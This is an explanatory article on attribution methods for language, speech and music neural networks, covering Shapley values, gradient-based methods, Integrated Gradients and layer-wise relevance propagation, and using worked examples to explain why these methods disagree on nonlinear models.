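# Attribution methods for neural networks of language, speech and music, and why they must simplify

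## What attribution is and why a nonlinear network has no single correct answer

In machine learning, attribution explains one output of a trained model by giving each part of the input a number for its contribution. If a model has rated a film review as negative, an attribution might give large negative numbers to "dull" and "overlong" and a number near zero to "the". The same techniques apply to speech recognisers, where the parts are stretches of sound, and to music models, where a part can be a single instrument in a recording. Developers use the numbers to find out why a model made a mistake, or to check whether a correct answer rests on sensible evidence.

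Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the parts identically. Noise and computational shortcuts can cause some disagreement of this kind, but some would remain even with unlimited computing power, as a two-word example can show.

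### The basic terms

Attribution methods treat a neural network as a function. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) writes it as f, which takes a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d and returns one number, the score. In a classifier, the score is the amount of evidence for one class. A network that sorts pictures into a thousand classes has a thousand scores, and each attribution explains one of them.

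Text and sound must be turned into numbers before a network can process them, and these numbers rarely match the units a person would pick. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of several hundred or more numbers learned in training. Methods that work on the embedding produce a score for every number in that list, and researchers then have to combine these into one score per token. Some speech models take the waveform as input, which has thousands of air-pressure values for each second of audio. Other speech models, and many music models, take a spectrogram, a grid in which each cell holds the energy in one frequency band during one short moment. A single pressure value or grid cell means nothing to a listener, so researchers group them into time spans, regions or instrument tracks. An input part is whatever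 unit receives a score in the end.

Every contribution is measured against a reference input, called the baseline and written b below. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* relates this to the way people assign blame, by asking whether the outcome would have changed without the supposed cause. The baseline represents the absence of that cause. For an image, it might be a black picture. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) replaced a token with a padding token, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length, in the language models BERT and GPT-2, and replaced a stretch of sound with silence in the speech model wav2vec 2.0. An attribution has completeness if its numbers sum to f(x) − f(b), the score for the input minus the score for the baseline.

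An attribution can be complete and still describe the model badly. For example, one that assigned the whole difference to the first word of every review would add up perfectly but would lack faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model does, as opposed to what looks plausible to a person. Researchers have no correct answers against which to check faithfulness because, as Samek and colleagues point out, writing them would take an expert who already understood how the network decides. They use indirect checks instead. The best known is the deletion test, which removes the highest-scored parts first and measures how far the output changes. Reliability is a separate property, the degree to which a method gives the same answer when someone repeats the measurement under similar conditions. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution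 methods for speech classification*, found the standard methods generally unreliable on speech, except for methods that alter whole words in tasks that depend on words.

### Models that split exactly

For a linear model there is nothing to argue about. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d

Subtract the score for the baseline and the constant w₀ cancels:

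f(x) − f(b) = w₁(x₁ − b₁) + … + w_d(x_d − b_d)

Each term on the right contains only one input part, so the contribution of part i is its weight times (value minus baseline), and the contributions sum exactly to the whole difference. For example, a model might score reviews by adding 3 for every "good" and subtracting 2 for every "slow". A review with two uses of "good" and one of "slow" scores +4, of which "good" contributes +6 and "slow" −2. The split is exact because each word's effect doesn't depend on the others, so removing "slow" raises the score by 2 whatever else the review contains.

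The model does not have to be linear for this to work. If it is a sum of functions that each depend on one part of the input, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then part i contributes f_i(x_i) − f_i(b_i), and the contributions again add up to the full change in output, however nonlinear each function is. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, tried this on the function 2x₁ + x₂² + x₃³, at the point where every input equals 1. Against a baseline of zero, the contributions are 2, 1 and 1. They measured each part alone, by deleting it from the full input, and with the Shapley value, which averages over many combinations of inputs. The three procedures agreed.

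The baseline still matters in a model like this. When Fumagalli and colleagues replaced absent inputs with values drawn from the data instead of zero, the contribution of x₂ fell from 1 to 0, because x₂² also averages 1 across the data. Both answers are exact, but the first compares the input with zero and the second with a typical case.

### "Not good"

Now imagine a sentiment model with these scores:

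| Words the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "good" | +3 |
| "not good" | −2 |

Each row keeps some of the words and treats the rest as absent. The set of kept words is called a coalition, and the value function gives the model's output for every coalition. Here the table contains the entire value function, so it shows everything about how the model scores these words.

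The two words alone add up to +2, and the phrase scores −2. The gap of −4 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

−2 − (−1) − (+3) + 0 = −4

One way to measure how much "good" contributed is to add it to the empty text. The score goes from 0 to +3, so "good" contributed +3. Another way is to delete it from the phrase. The score goes from −2 to −1, so "good" contributed −1. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 existing methods into one scheme, in which these two procedures are called "include individual" and "remove individual". Far more methods use the second, including occlusion, which blanks out one piece of the input at a time.

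| | Scored alone | Scored by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | −5 |
| "good" | +3 | −1 |
| Sum | +2 | −6 |

Neither column satisfies completeness, because neither column's scores add up to −2, the amount to explain. Scoring each word alone leaves out the −4, while scoring by deletion counts it twice, once for each word.

Requiring the scores to add up to the correct total does not determine how to divide the interaction between the words. If "not" carries a share t of the interaction and "good" carries the remaining 1 − t, then "not" gets −1 − 4t and "good" gets 3 − 4(1 − t), which add up to −2 for any t. With t = 1 the scores are −5 and +3, and with t = 0 they are −1 and −1. An even division, which is the Shapley answer, gives −3 and +1. Even the sign of the score for "good" depends on the choice of t, since "good" counts in favour of a positive verdict only if it carries less than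 three quarters of the −4.

The model's score is −n + 3g − 4ng, where n is 1 if "not" is present, g is 1 if "good" is present, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term is nonzero only when both words are present, and it is symmetric in n and g, so no fact about the model determines how to divide the −4 between them. Examining the network's internals might reveal the layer at which the two words interact, but the −4 would still come from their interaction. An English speaker will want to assign all of it to "not", because "not" expresses negation. That may be a sensible convention, but it relies on knowledge of English.

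Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), under the heading "Disagreement Without Error". With the baseline (0, 0), two standard methods both give each input one half. If the baseline is (1, 0) instead, one of those methods gives the first input 0 and the second input 1, although the model and the prediction are the same. The scores in the sentiment example also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the text "not" instead of the empty text, "good" is the only word that changes and receives −1, the same as its score by deletion. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and for models with interactions it is hard to see how there could be one.

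The effect also appears in trained models. Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a version of DistilBERT, a compact language model, tuned on film reviews to score sentiment from −1 to 1. The sentence scored about 0.81 and a text with every word masked scored about 0.54, so an attribution had only about 0.27 to divide among the words. Measured alone, "but" lowered the score. Deleting it from the full sentence also lowered the score, which means its contribution there was positive. The sign changed because "but" interacts positively with "bad" and "enjoyable". This single example, which the researchers wrote themselves, doesn't show how often a word's contribution changes sign.

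One simple way to avoid the disagreement is to treat "not good" as a single input part. Its contribution is then −2, whether measured by presenting the phrase alone or by deleting it, but the score no longer gives any information about the two separate words. Every choice of input parts involves this tradeoff, because interactions within a part are absorbed into its score, while interactions between parts remain.

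### Where interactions come from

A network built only from linear steps would be a linear function however many layers it had, so interactions between inputs must come from nonlinear steps. Samek and colleagues describe a typical layer as a linear step, which mixes many inputs into sums, followed by an activation function, which transforms each sum nonlinearly. This combination is enough to create interactions. The most familiar activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Either input alone yields 0 and both together yield 1, so the output comes entirely from their interaction. Attention, which lets each token in a transformer draw on the others, gives the tokens weights that must sum to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the total weight of the rest. It then multiplies those weights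 by other quantities that also depend on the input. Normalisation layers divide a set of activations by their overall size or spread, so changing one activation rescales all the others. Some architectures also multiply two activations directly, which makes the effect of each depend on the other.

The choice of score can introduce interactions between inputs. Suppose a model's log-odds start at zero and each of two words adds 2, with no interaction. The corresponding probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with one word and to 0.98 with both. Adding either word alone therefore raises the probability by 0.38, but deleting it when both are present lowers the probability by only 0.10, even though the word changes the log-odds by 2 in both cases.

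### Two approximations that people confuse

It is common to hear that an attribution is "only an approximation", and the phrase covers two quite different losses.

The first comes from the form of the answer. An additive summary describes the output as a constant plus one number per input part. Sarpong and Commey show that several of the best-known methods share this form and differ in how they compute the numbers. For "not good", the summary must reproduce four scores with three numbers. If the constant is 0, "not" is −1 and "good" is +3, the summary predicts +2 for the phrase, which is wrong by 4. Adjusting the numbers to get the phrase right moves the error to one of the other rows. With 20 input parts, the summary has 21 numbers to represent 1,048,576 coalitions. Unless the model is additive, the summary loses information even if every number is exact.

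The second loss comes from the amount of computation the summary requires. Scoring a part alone or by deletion takes two evaluations of the model. The Shapley value needs the output for every coalition, 2^d of them for d parts, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 parts, fewer than the number of words in most paragraphs. A better algorithm is unlikely to solve this in general. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that exact computation is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle when finding even one is hard. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that the computation is hard for several common kinds of neural network, even in the simple version where absent parts take fixed baseline values. These are worst-case results, and a particular small network may still be manageable.

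Practitioners therefore estimate the values, for example by adding the parts to the baseline in a random order, recording how the score changes with each one, and averaging over many orders. The variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so using four times as many halves the typical error. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares 24 algorithms by how each one makes the estimate tractable and by how it removes a part, a choice that more computing power does not settle.

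The two losses are easy to tell apart in practice. If the same sampling method gives different numbers on two runs, the difference is estimation error, and more samples will shrink it. More samples would not affect the difference between +3 and −1 for "good", because both figures are calculated exactly from four known scores.

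## How gradient methods approximate the network

A linear model's output splits exactly into contributions from each part of the input, so one way to explain a nonlinear network is to replace it with a linear model that agrees with it around the input in question. Gradient methods use calculus to find that model. They can score all the parts with one forward and one backward run of the network, whereas scoring by deletion takes a separate run for each part. However, the linear model may agree with the network only very close to the input.

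### The straight-line approximation

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output as input number i changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all these slopes. The Taylor expansion uses it to predict the output at another input z, with every derivative taken at x:

f(z) = f(x) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ · (zᵢ − xᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ · (zᵢ − xᵢ)(zⱼ − xⱼ) + …

Gradient methods keep f(x) and the first sum, which together make a linear function of z, and drop the rest. In the double sum, the terms with i = j describe curvature, which is how an input's effect changes with its own value, and the terms with i ≠ j describe interactions between two inputs. Later terms add finer curvature and interactions among larger groups of inputs.

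In the "not good" example, the score was −n + 3g − 4ng. If the formula also holds for values of n and g between 0 and 1, the slopes at the full phrase, where both are 1, are −1 − 4g = −5 for "not" and 3 − 4n = −1 for "good". These slopes equal the deletion scores because the formula is linear in each word separately. The straight-line approximation from the full phrase predicts a score of −2 + 5 + 1 = +4 for the empty text, but the actual score is 0. The difference of −4 is the interaction term, which the approximation omits. At the empty text, the slopes are −1 and +3, which are the scores of each word alone.

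A network of linear steps and ReLUs is exactly linear within each of many small regions, so its second derivatives are zero there and the interactions between inputs come from the kinks where regions meet. For example, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a slope of 1 in each input at (1, 1), and its higher derivatives there are all zero. The linear approximation at that point still predicts −1 at (0, 0), where the unit outputs 0. Adding more terms to the expansion would not help, because derivatives at one point contain no information about a kink elsewhere.

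### Saliency and gradient times input

The simplest gradient method, saliency, scores each input number by the size of the output's slope with respect to it, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced it for image classifiers, where a high value marks a pixel that needs only a small change to affect the class score. After the network computes the score, backpropagation, which is also used in training, applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. One backward pass produces every partial derivative, however many inputs there are. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) used the same calculation on word embeddings.

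Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a part of the input, not how much that part contributed. In a linear model that adds 3 for every "good", the saliency of "good" is 3 even in a review that doesn't contain the word. Saliency also takes the absolute value of the gradient, which hides whether a part counts for or against the output. For this reason, Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) left it out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

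Gradient times input comes closer to a contribution:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input uses the rule for linear models with the local slope in place of the fixed weight, and it takes one backward pass. Most implementations set the baseline b to zero, which leaves xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For text, summing these products over the numbers in a token's embedding gives one signed score per token.

With a zero baseline, an input whose value is zero always gets a score of zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is 0, the explanation cannot highlight the ball. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses the values that a second, real text produces as the baseline instead of zero. It also applies the formula to activations inside the network, as does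 the related method of attribution patching, described in the next section.

For "not good", gradient times input gives the same scores as deletion, so it lacks completeness too.

### Saturation

A more damaging failure can occur with only one input. Let f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until x = 1 and then stays flat. Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the rise. But the output has saturated by x = 2, so the slope there is 0, and both saliency and gradient times input give x a score of 0.

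The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog describes a photograph that Inception, an image classifier, gave a probability of 0.999961 of showing a fireboat. The products of gradient and input added up to 0.000046. They also highlighted pixels below a bridge, with no apparent connection to the boat. Darkening the picture step by step towards black hardly changed the probability until the brightness had fallen to about a fifth of the original.

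Part of the flattening in such a case comes from using a probability as the score, because a probability cannot rise above 1. Explaining the log-odds instead removes that ceiling, but it does not fix units inside the network that have stopped responding.

### Averaging around the input

SmoothGrad tries to improve on the single slope by averaging slopes over slightly altered copies of the input:

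scoreᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. The method adds noise and takes the gradient n times, which requires n backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues proposed it after finding that the slopes for a single pixel changed sharply between two images that looked identical to a person. Such an unstable slope is a poor measure of the pixel's importance, and they argued that a local average would be a better one. In their view, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

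"Worked best" here means that the pictures looked more coherent. The researchers inspected a random sample of 200 images by eye, so their evidence concerns appearance much more than faithfulness.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that averaging also leaves most weaknesses of the underlying method in place. Saturation is one of them. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 (20% of the range from 0 to 2) reaches the sloping part of the function in about 0.6% of draws, so the average slope is about 0.006, barely above the slope of 0 without noise.

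### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average over a set of inputs that is certain to include the climb. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows the straight line from the baseline to the input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

The network receives the baseline at α = 0, the actual input at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. If the input is an image and the baseline is black, the blends are darker versions of the image. In practice, a program picks m points on the line, runs one forward and one backward pass at each, averages the m gradients, and multiplies the average by xᵢ − bᵢ.

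For f(x) = min(x, 1), with x = 2 and baseline 0, the blends are the points 2α. The slope is 1 in the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 in the second half. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in output.

On the line from the empty text to "not good", n and g both equal α. The slope for "not" is −1 − 4α, which averages −3, and the slope for "good" is 3 − 4α, which averages +1. These scores sum to −2, as they should, and each word gets half of the interaction.

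Completeness holds in general, and the proof is short. Write h(α) = f(b + α(x − b)) for the output along the line, so that h(0) = f(b) and h(1) = f(x). The chain rule gives

h′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b))

and by the fundamental theorem of calculus

f(x) − f(b) = ∫₀¹ h′(α) dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

Each term of the last sum is the score of one input. ReLU kinks cause no problem if the line crosses them without running along one, because the slope is then undefined only at isolated points.

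### How many steps are enough

The proof applies to the exact integral, which a computer approximates with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues evaluate the gradient at α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. For min(x, 1), taking the slope at the kink as 0, ten steps give 0.8, fifty give 0.96 and a hundred give 0.98. A single step uses only the slope at the input itself, so it is the same as gradient times input and gives 0. The result also depends on where the points are placed. Ten points at the midpoints of ten equal intervals happen to give exactly 1.

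*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of the Riemann sum when the gradient changes smoothly. Each step contributes at most half the gradient's rate of change times the square of the step's length. Doubling the number of equal steps roughly halves the bound. For a given number of steps, the bound is smaller when more of them fall where the gradient changes fast.

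Completeness lets a user check the approximation. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(b) is exactly the numerical error of the total. A user can compute this gap and add steps until it is small. The individual scores may still be wrong, because their errors can cancel in the sum.

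The number of steps needed varies widely between models. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. On 1,012 images, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports an error below 1% of the output difference even with the fewest steps tested, and a negligible error at 64. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of a language model, used 512 points for 123 of its 128 baselines and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations in the final calculation.

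Past a certain point, adding steps to integrated gradients may not change anything a user would notice. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to BERTAgent, a language model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. The numerical error kept falling up to about 300 steps, but deletion tests gave almost the same results with 50 steps as with 1,000.

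### Expected gradients

Integrated Gradients still depends on a single baseline. With a black one, black pixels score zero, the same blind spot as before. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average over many baselines, which they draw from the training data:

scoreᵢ = E[(xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b))]

The expectation E is over a random baseline b and a random position α between 0 and 1. Each sample therefore uses one training example as the baseline, one point on the line from it to the input, and one backward pass. This avoids computing a full integral for every baseline. The researchers wanted to use the scores during training to penalise a model for relying on the wrong inputs, and one sample per example at each step was enough for that.

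Expected gradients scored higher than Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks with synthetic data, but usually by a small margin. On the first benchmark, expected gradients scored 3.73, Integrated Gradients 3.67 and plain gradients 0.10. Plain gradients lack the factor xᵢ − bᵢ, which could explain much of their lower score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of averaging.

When scores are averaged over several baselines, they sum to f(x) minus the average output over those baselines, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) states. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1 and a baseline of 1.5 gives a score of 0, so an even mix of the two gives 0.5. Averaging also treats every baseline as equally relevant to the input, which *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises as a source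 of unstable scores.

| Method | Score of input i | Backward passes | Average taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | size of the slope at x | 1 | nothing, a single point |
| Gradient times input | (xᵢ − bᵢ) × slope at x | 1 | nothing, a single point |
| SmoothGrad | mean slope | n, often about 50 | noisy copies of x |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − bᵢ) × mean slope | m, from about 20 to 2,000 | the line from b to x |
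| Expected gradients | mean of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × slope | one per sample | baselines and positions on their lines to x |

### Choosing the baseline and the path

For f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2, Integrated Gradients gives an attribution of 1 with a baseline of 0, and 0 with any baseline of 1 or more. Both results are correct, because the method attributes the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, both outputs are 1, so the attribution is 0.

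Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal of its own. The second condition is needed because an adversarially altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", yet attributions measured from it would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two conditions but produce different attributions.

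The path is a separate choice, and it determines how the interaction is divided between the inputs. In the "not good" example, if the path brings in "not" first and then "good", the slope for each word is −1 as it enters, so both words score −1. Bringing in "good" first gives +3 to "good" and −5 to "not". A curved path with n = α and g = α² gives about −2.33 to "not" and +0.33 to "good". Each pair of scores sums to −2, because the proof of completeness works for any smooth path or sequence of smooth stretches from the baseline to the input.

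Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the straight line, mostly because it can cross regions where gradients are erratic or flat. *FRInGe* (2026) surveys several, including Guided Integrated Gradients, which first moves along the inputs with small slopes, and Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred picture and sharpens it. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) describes another that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to keep the intermediate pictures realistic. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) moves the inputs together according to their causal relations. These paths may well be less noisy, but each divides interactions differently, and a cleaner picture is not evidence that the division is better.

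### Points between words

An image halfway to black is just a darker image, but the midpoint between the embeddings of "good" and a padding token matches no token, so no text could produce it. The network still returns an output and a gradient at such points, though nothing in training required its behaviour there to make sense. These points supply almost all the gradients in the average.

Even the baseline may not correspond to any text. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding, which they acknowledged isn't a valid input. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the all-zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

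Two repairs change the path. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) chooses intermediate points close to the embeddings of real words, and measures success by the distance from each point to the nearest word. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time, rather than all at once, and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. With 300 steps per word, a 20-word sentence then takes 6,000 backward passes instead of 300.

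For BERTAgent, neither Sequential Integrated Gradients nor the discretized version seems worth using over ordinary Integrated Gradients. Aghababaei and colleagues compared methods on about 4,700 tweets and sentences, measuring how much the output changed when they removed the highest-scored words and when they kept only those words. Sequential Integrated Gradients took about ten times as long as the ordinary method and did better only on the removal test, for texts of up to ten tokens. They left out the discretized version because earlier work had found no consistent gain on RoBERTa, the model underlying BERTAgent. GradientSHAP, a standard implementation of expected gradients, did worse than Integrated Gradients on both tests. It ran with its default settings in about a tenth of the time, so it probably averaged far fewer gradients, and its worse results may be due more to the sample size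 than to the method.

The same researchers tried four baselines: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average of all embeddings. The choice made little difference overall. The mask baseline did slightly but consistently worse than the others on both tests, even though it had the smallest numerical error, so an accurate integral does not guarantee a good ranking.

That result seems to conflict with *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which argues that the mask token is the natural baseline. Its diffusion language model learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so the mask has a learned meaning of "no information here". RoBERTa also trains on masked text, but with only a small share of the tokens hidden at a time, so a sentence made entirely of masks is unlike its training data. This could explain the difference, though neither paper tests it. Even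 for diffusion models, the argument supports the endpoints better than the points on the line between them, because training replaces a token entirely with the mask and never with a blend of the two.

Models that write text from left to right, as most large language models do, have no token trained to represent missing input. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to such models from an all-zero baseline and concludes that it performs poorly, because the path from the baseline to the input runs far outside the training data and artefacts dominate the scores. A finding about a 2025 classifier of short texts may therefore not apply to these models.

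### The axiomatic case and its limit

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated errors in the attribution method from faults in the model or artifacts of altering the input. So they listed properties that any attribution method should have and checked which methods had them.

The completeness axiom implies another, sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in only one part and their outputs differ, that part must get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this when the network saturates. Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function, even if their layers are arranged differently. Gradients satisfy it automatically, but some of the propagation rules in the next section do not. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any part of the input that doesn't affect the output. Under linearity, if a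 model is a weighted sum of two networks, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates this axiom with ensembles of models that vote. Symmetry requires equal scores for two parts that have interchangeable roles in the function and are equal to each other in both the input and the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line satisfies symmetry. In the "not good" example, linearity lets us attribute each term of −n + 3g − 4ng separately and add the results. By the dummy axiom and completeness, the first term gives −1 to "not" and the second gives +3 to "good". The third term, −4ng, is symmetric in the two words, so each gets −2. The totals are −3 for "not" and +1 for "good", as before.

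Only the symmetry axiom determined how the interaction was divided, and someone who assigns negation to "not" can reasonably reject that rule of fairness. Integrated Gradients is also unique only among methods that use a single path. If a method may average over several paths, others satisfy the same axioms, including the Shapley value. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offers further sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients, but Sarpong and Commey reply that results of this kind fix the class of methods or the path in advance.

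Each axiom constrains the scores relative to a given baseline, but none determines which baseline to use. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the score is 1 with a baseline of 0 and 0 with a baseline of 1.5, and both scores satisfy every axiom on the list.

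## How propagation rules make the network linear layer by layer

While gradient methods approximate the whole network at once, propagation methods approximate it one operation at a time. They pass the output score back through the layers, dividing the part that reaches each operation among that operation's inputs. The score can be divided exactly at a linear operation, so most of the choices concern the nonlinear operations, each of which the method replaces with a linear rule.

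### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues designed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to score individual pixels for image classifiers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early paper to apply it to transformers. A unit's relevance is the amount of the output score that LRP passes back to it. LRP aims to keep the total relevance the same at every layer, so that the scores of the input parts add up to f(x). Completeness, by contrast, requires these scores to add up to f(x) − f(b).

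Suppose unit j in a linear layer adds up contributions zᵢⱼ, each an incoming activation times a weight. LRP divides the unit's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to them:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

If a unit adds +6 and −2 to get 4 and has a relevance of 10, its inputs receive 15 and −5. These shares become very large when the contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of +100 and −99, a relevance of 1 is split into 100 and −99. The ε-rule therefore adds a small number ε to the magnitude of the sum before dividing by it. With ε = 0.25, the inputs receive 80 and −79.2. These shares are smaller, but they sum to 0.8, so a fifth of the relevance is lost.

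*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a purely linear network, the result equals the deletion score of each input.

### Activation functions and DeepLIFT

An activation function has one input and one output, so the simplest rule passes all the output's relevance to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls this the identity rule and notes that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the feed-forward layers, which contain these functions.

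The identity rule replaces the activation function's curve with a straight line from the origin to the current point. Many language models use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that computes x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At x = 1 the output is 0.84 but the slope is 1.08, so gradient times input gives x a score of 1.08, which is more than the whole output. At x = −1 the output is −0.16 and gradient times input gives +0.08, which has the wrong sign. In *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), the rule amounts to treating Φ(x) as a constant during the backward pass, so the scores are 0.84 and −0.16, the same as the outputs.

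DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, draws the line from a baseline instead of the origin. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input. At each activation function, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input. For min(x, 1), with baseline 0 and x = 2, this ratio is ½, so x scores 2 × ½ = 1, whereas gradient times input gave 0. Ancona and colleagues showed that both DeepLIFT and LRP with the ε-rule are gradient times input with another slope in place of each activation function's derivative.

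The starting point of the line can change the scores. A network could also compute min(x, 1) as 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so LRP assigns the whole score to the constant 1 and nothing to x. If min(x, 1) were a single activation function, LRP would give x a score of 1. LRP therefore violates the axiom of implementation invariance, since both networks compute the same function. DeepLIFT gives x a score of 1 in both networks, because the ReLU's output differs between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT violates the axiom in other cases.

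### Normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. For the activations 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the results are +1 and −1. Any other pair in which the first number is larger gives the same results. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient times input assigns no credit to either activation.

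With longer lists, the individual slopes can be nonzero, but their products with the activations still sum to zero, because multiplying all the activations by the same positive number doesn't change the output (ignoring a tiny constant that programs add to the divisor). Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this "relevance collapse".

The LRP rule holds the divisor constant and keeps the subtraction. In the example, the first output becomes 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1, so the activations receive 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1. The rule leaves out each activation's effect on the divisor, and therefore on the scale of all the others.

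### Products of two activations

An attention head multiplies vectors called values, one per token, by attention weights and sums the results. Suppose a weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5 to give 4. Gradient times input assigns 4 to each factor, for a total of 8. Setting either factor to zero removes the full 4, so deletion also assigns a total of 8.

One remedy is to freeze the weight, treating 0.8 as a fixed number. The value then receives all 4, and whatever made the weight 0.8 receives nothing. Ali and colleagues (2022) used this rule in a method that You and colleagues call CP-LRP. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead splits the credit equally, so the weight and the value receive 2 each.

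Both divisions add up to 4. When the weight and value are measured from zero, their product is pure interaction, like the −4 in "not good", and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer either division. The shares also depend on the choice of zero. If the weight's baseline were 0.2, as with attention spread evenly over five tokens, the value alone would account for 0.2 × 5 = 1, leaving an interaction of 3. Splitting that interaction evenly would give the value 2.5 in total and the weight 1.5.

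Each rule is a decision about which effects to leave out:

| Operation | What the rule does | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | divides in proportion to contributions | nothing, apart from what ε absorbs |
| Activation function | holds Φ(x) constant | the change in Φ(x) when x changes |
| Normalisation | holds the divisor constant | the effect of each activation on the scale of the others |
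| Attention, frozen | holds the weights constant | everything that set the weights |
| Product, equal split | gives half to each factor | any difference between the factors' roles |

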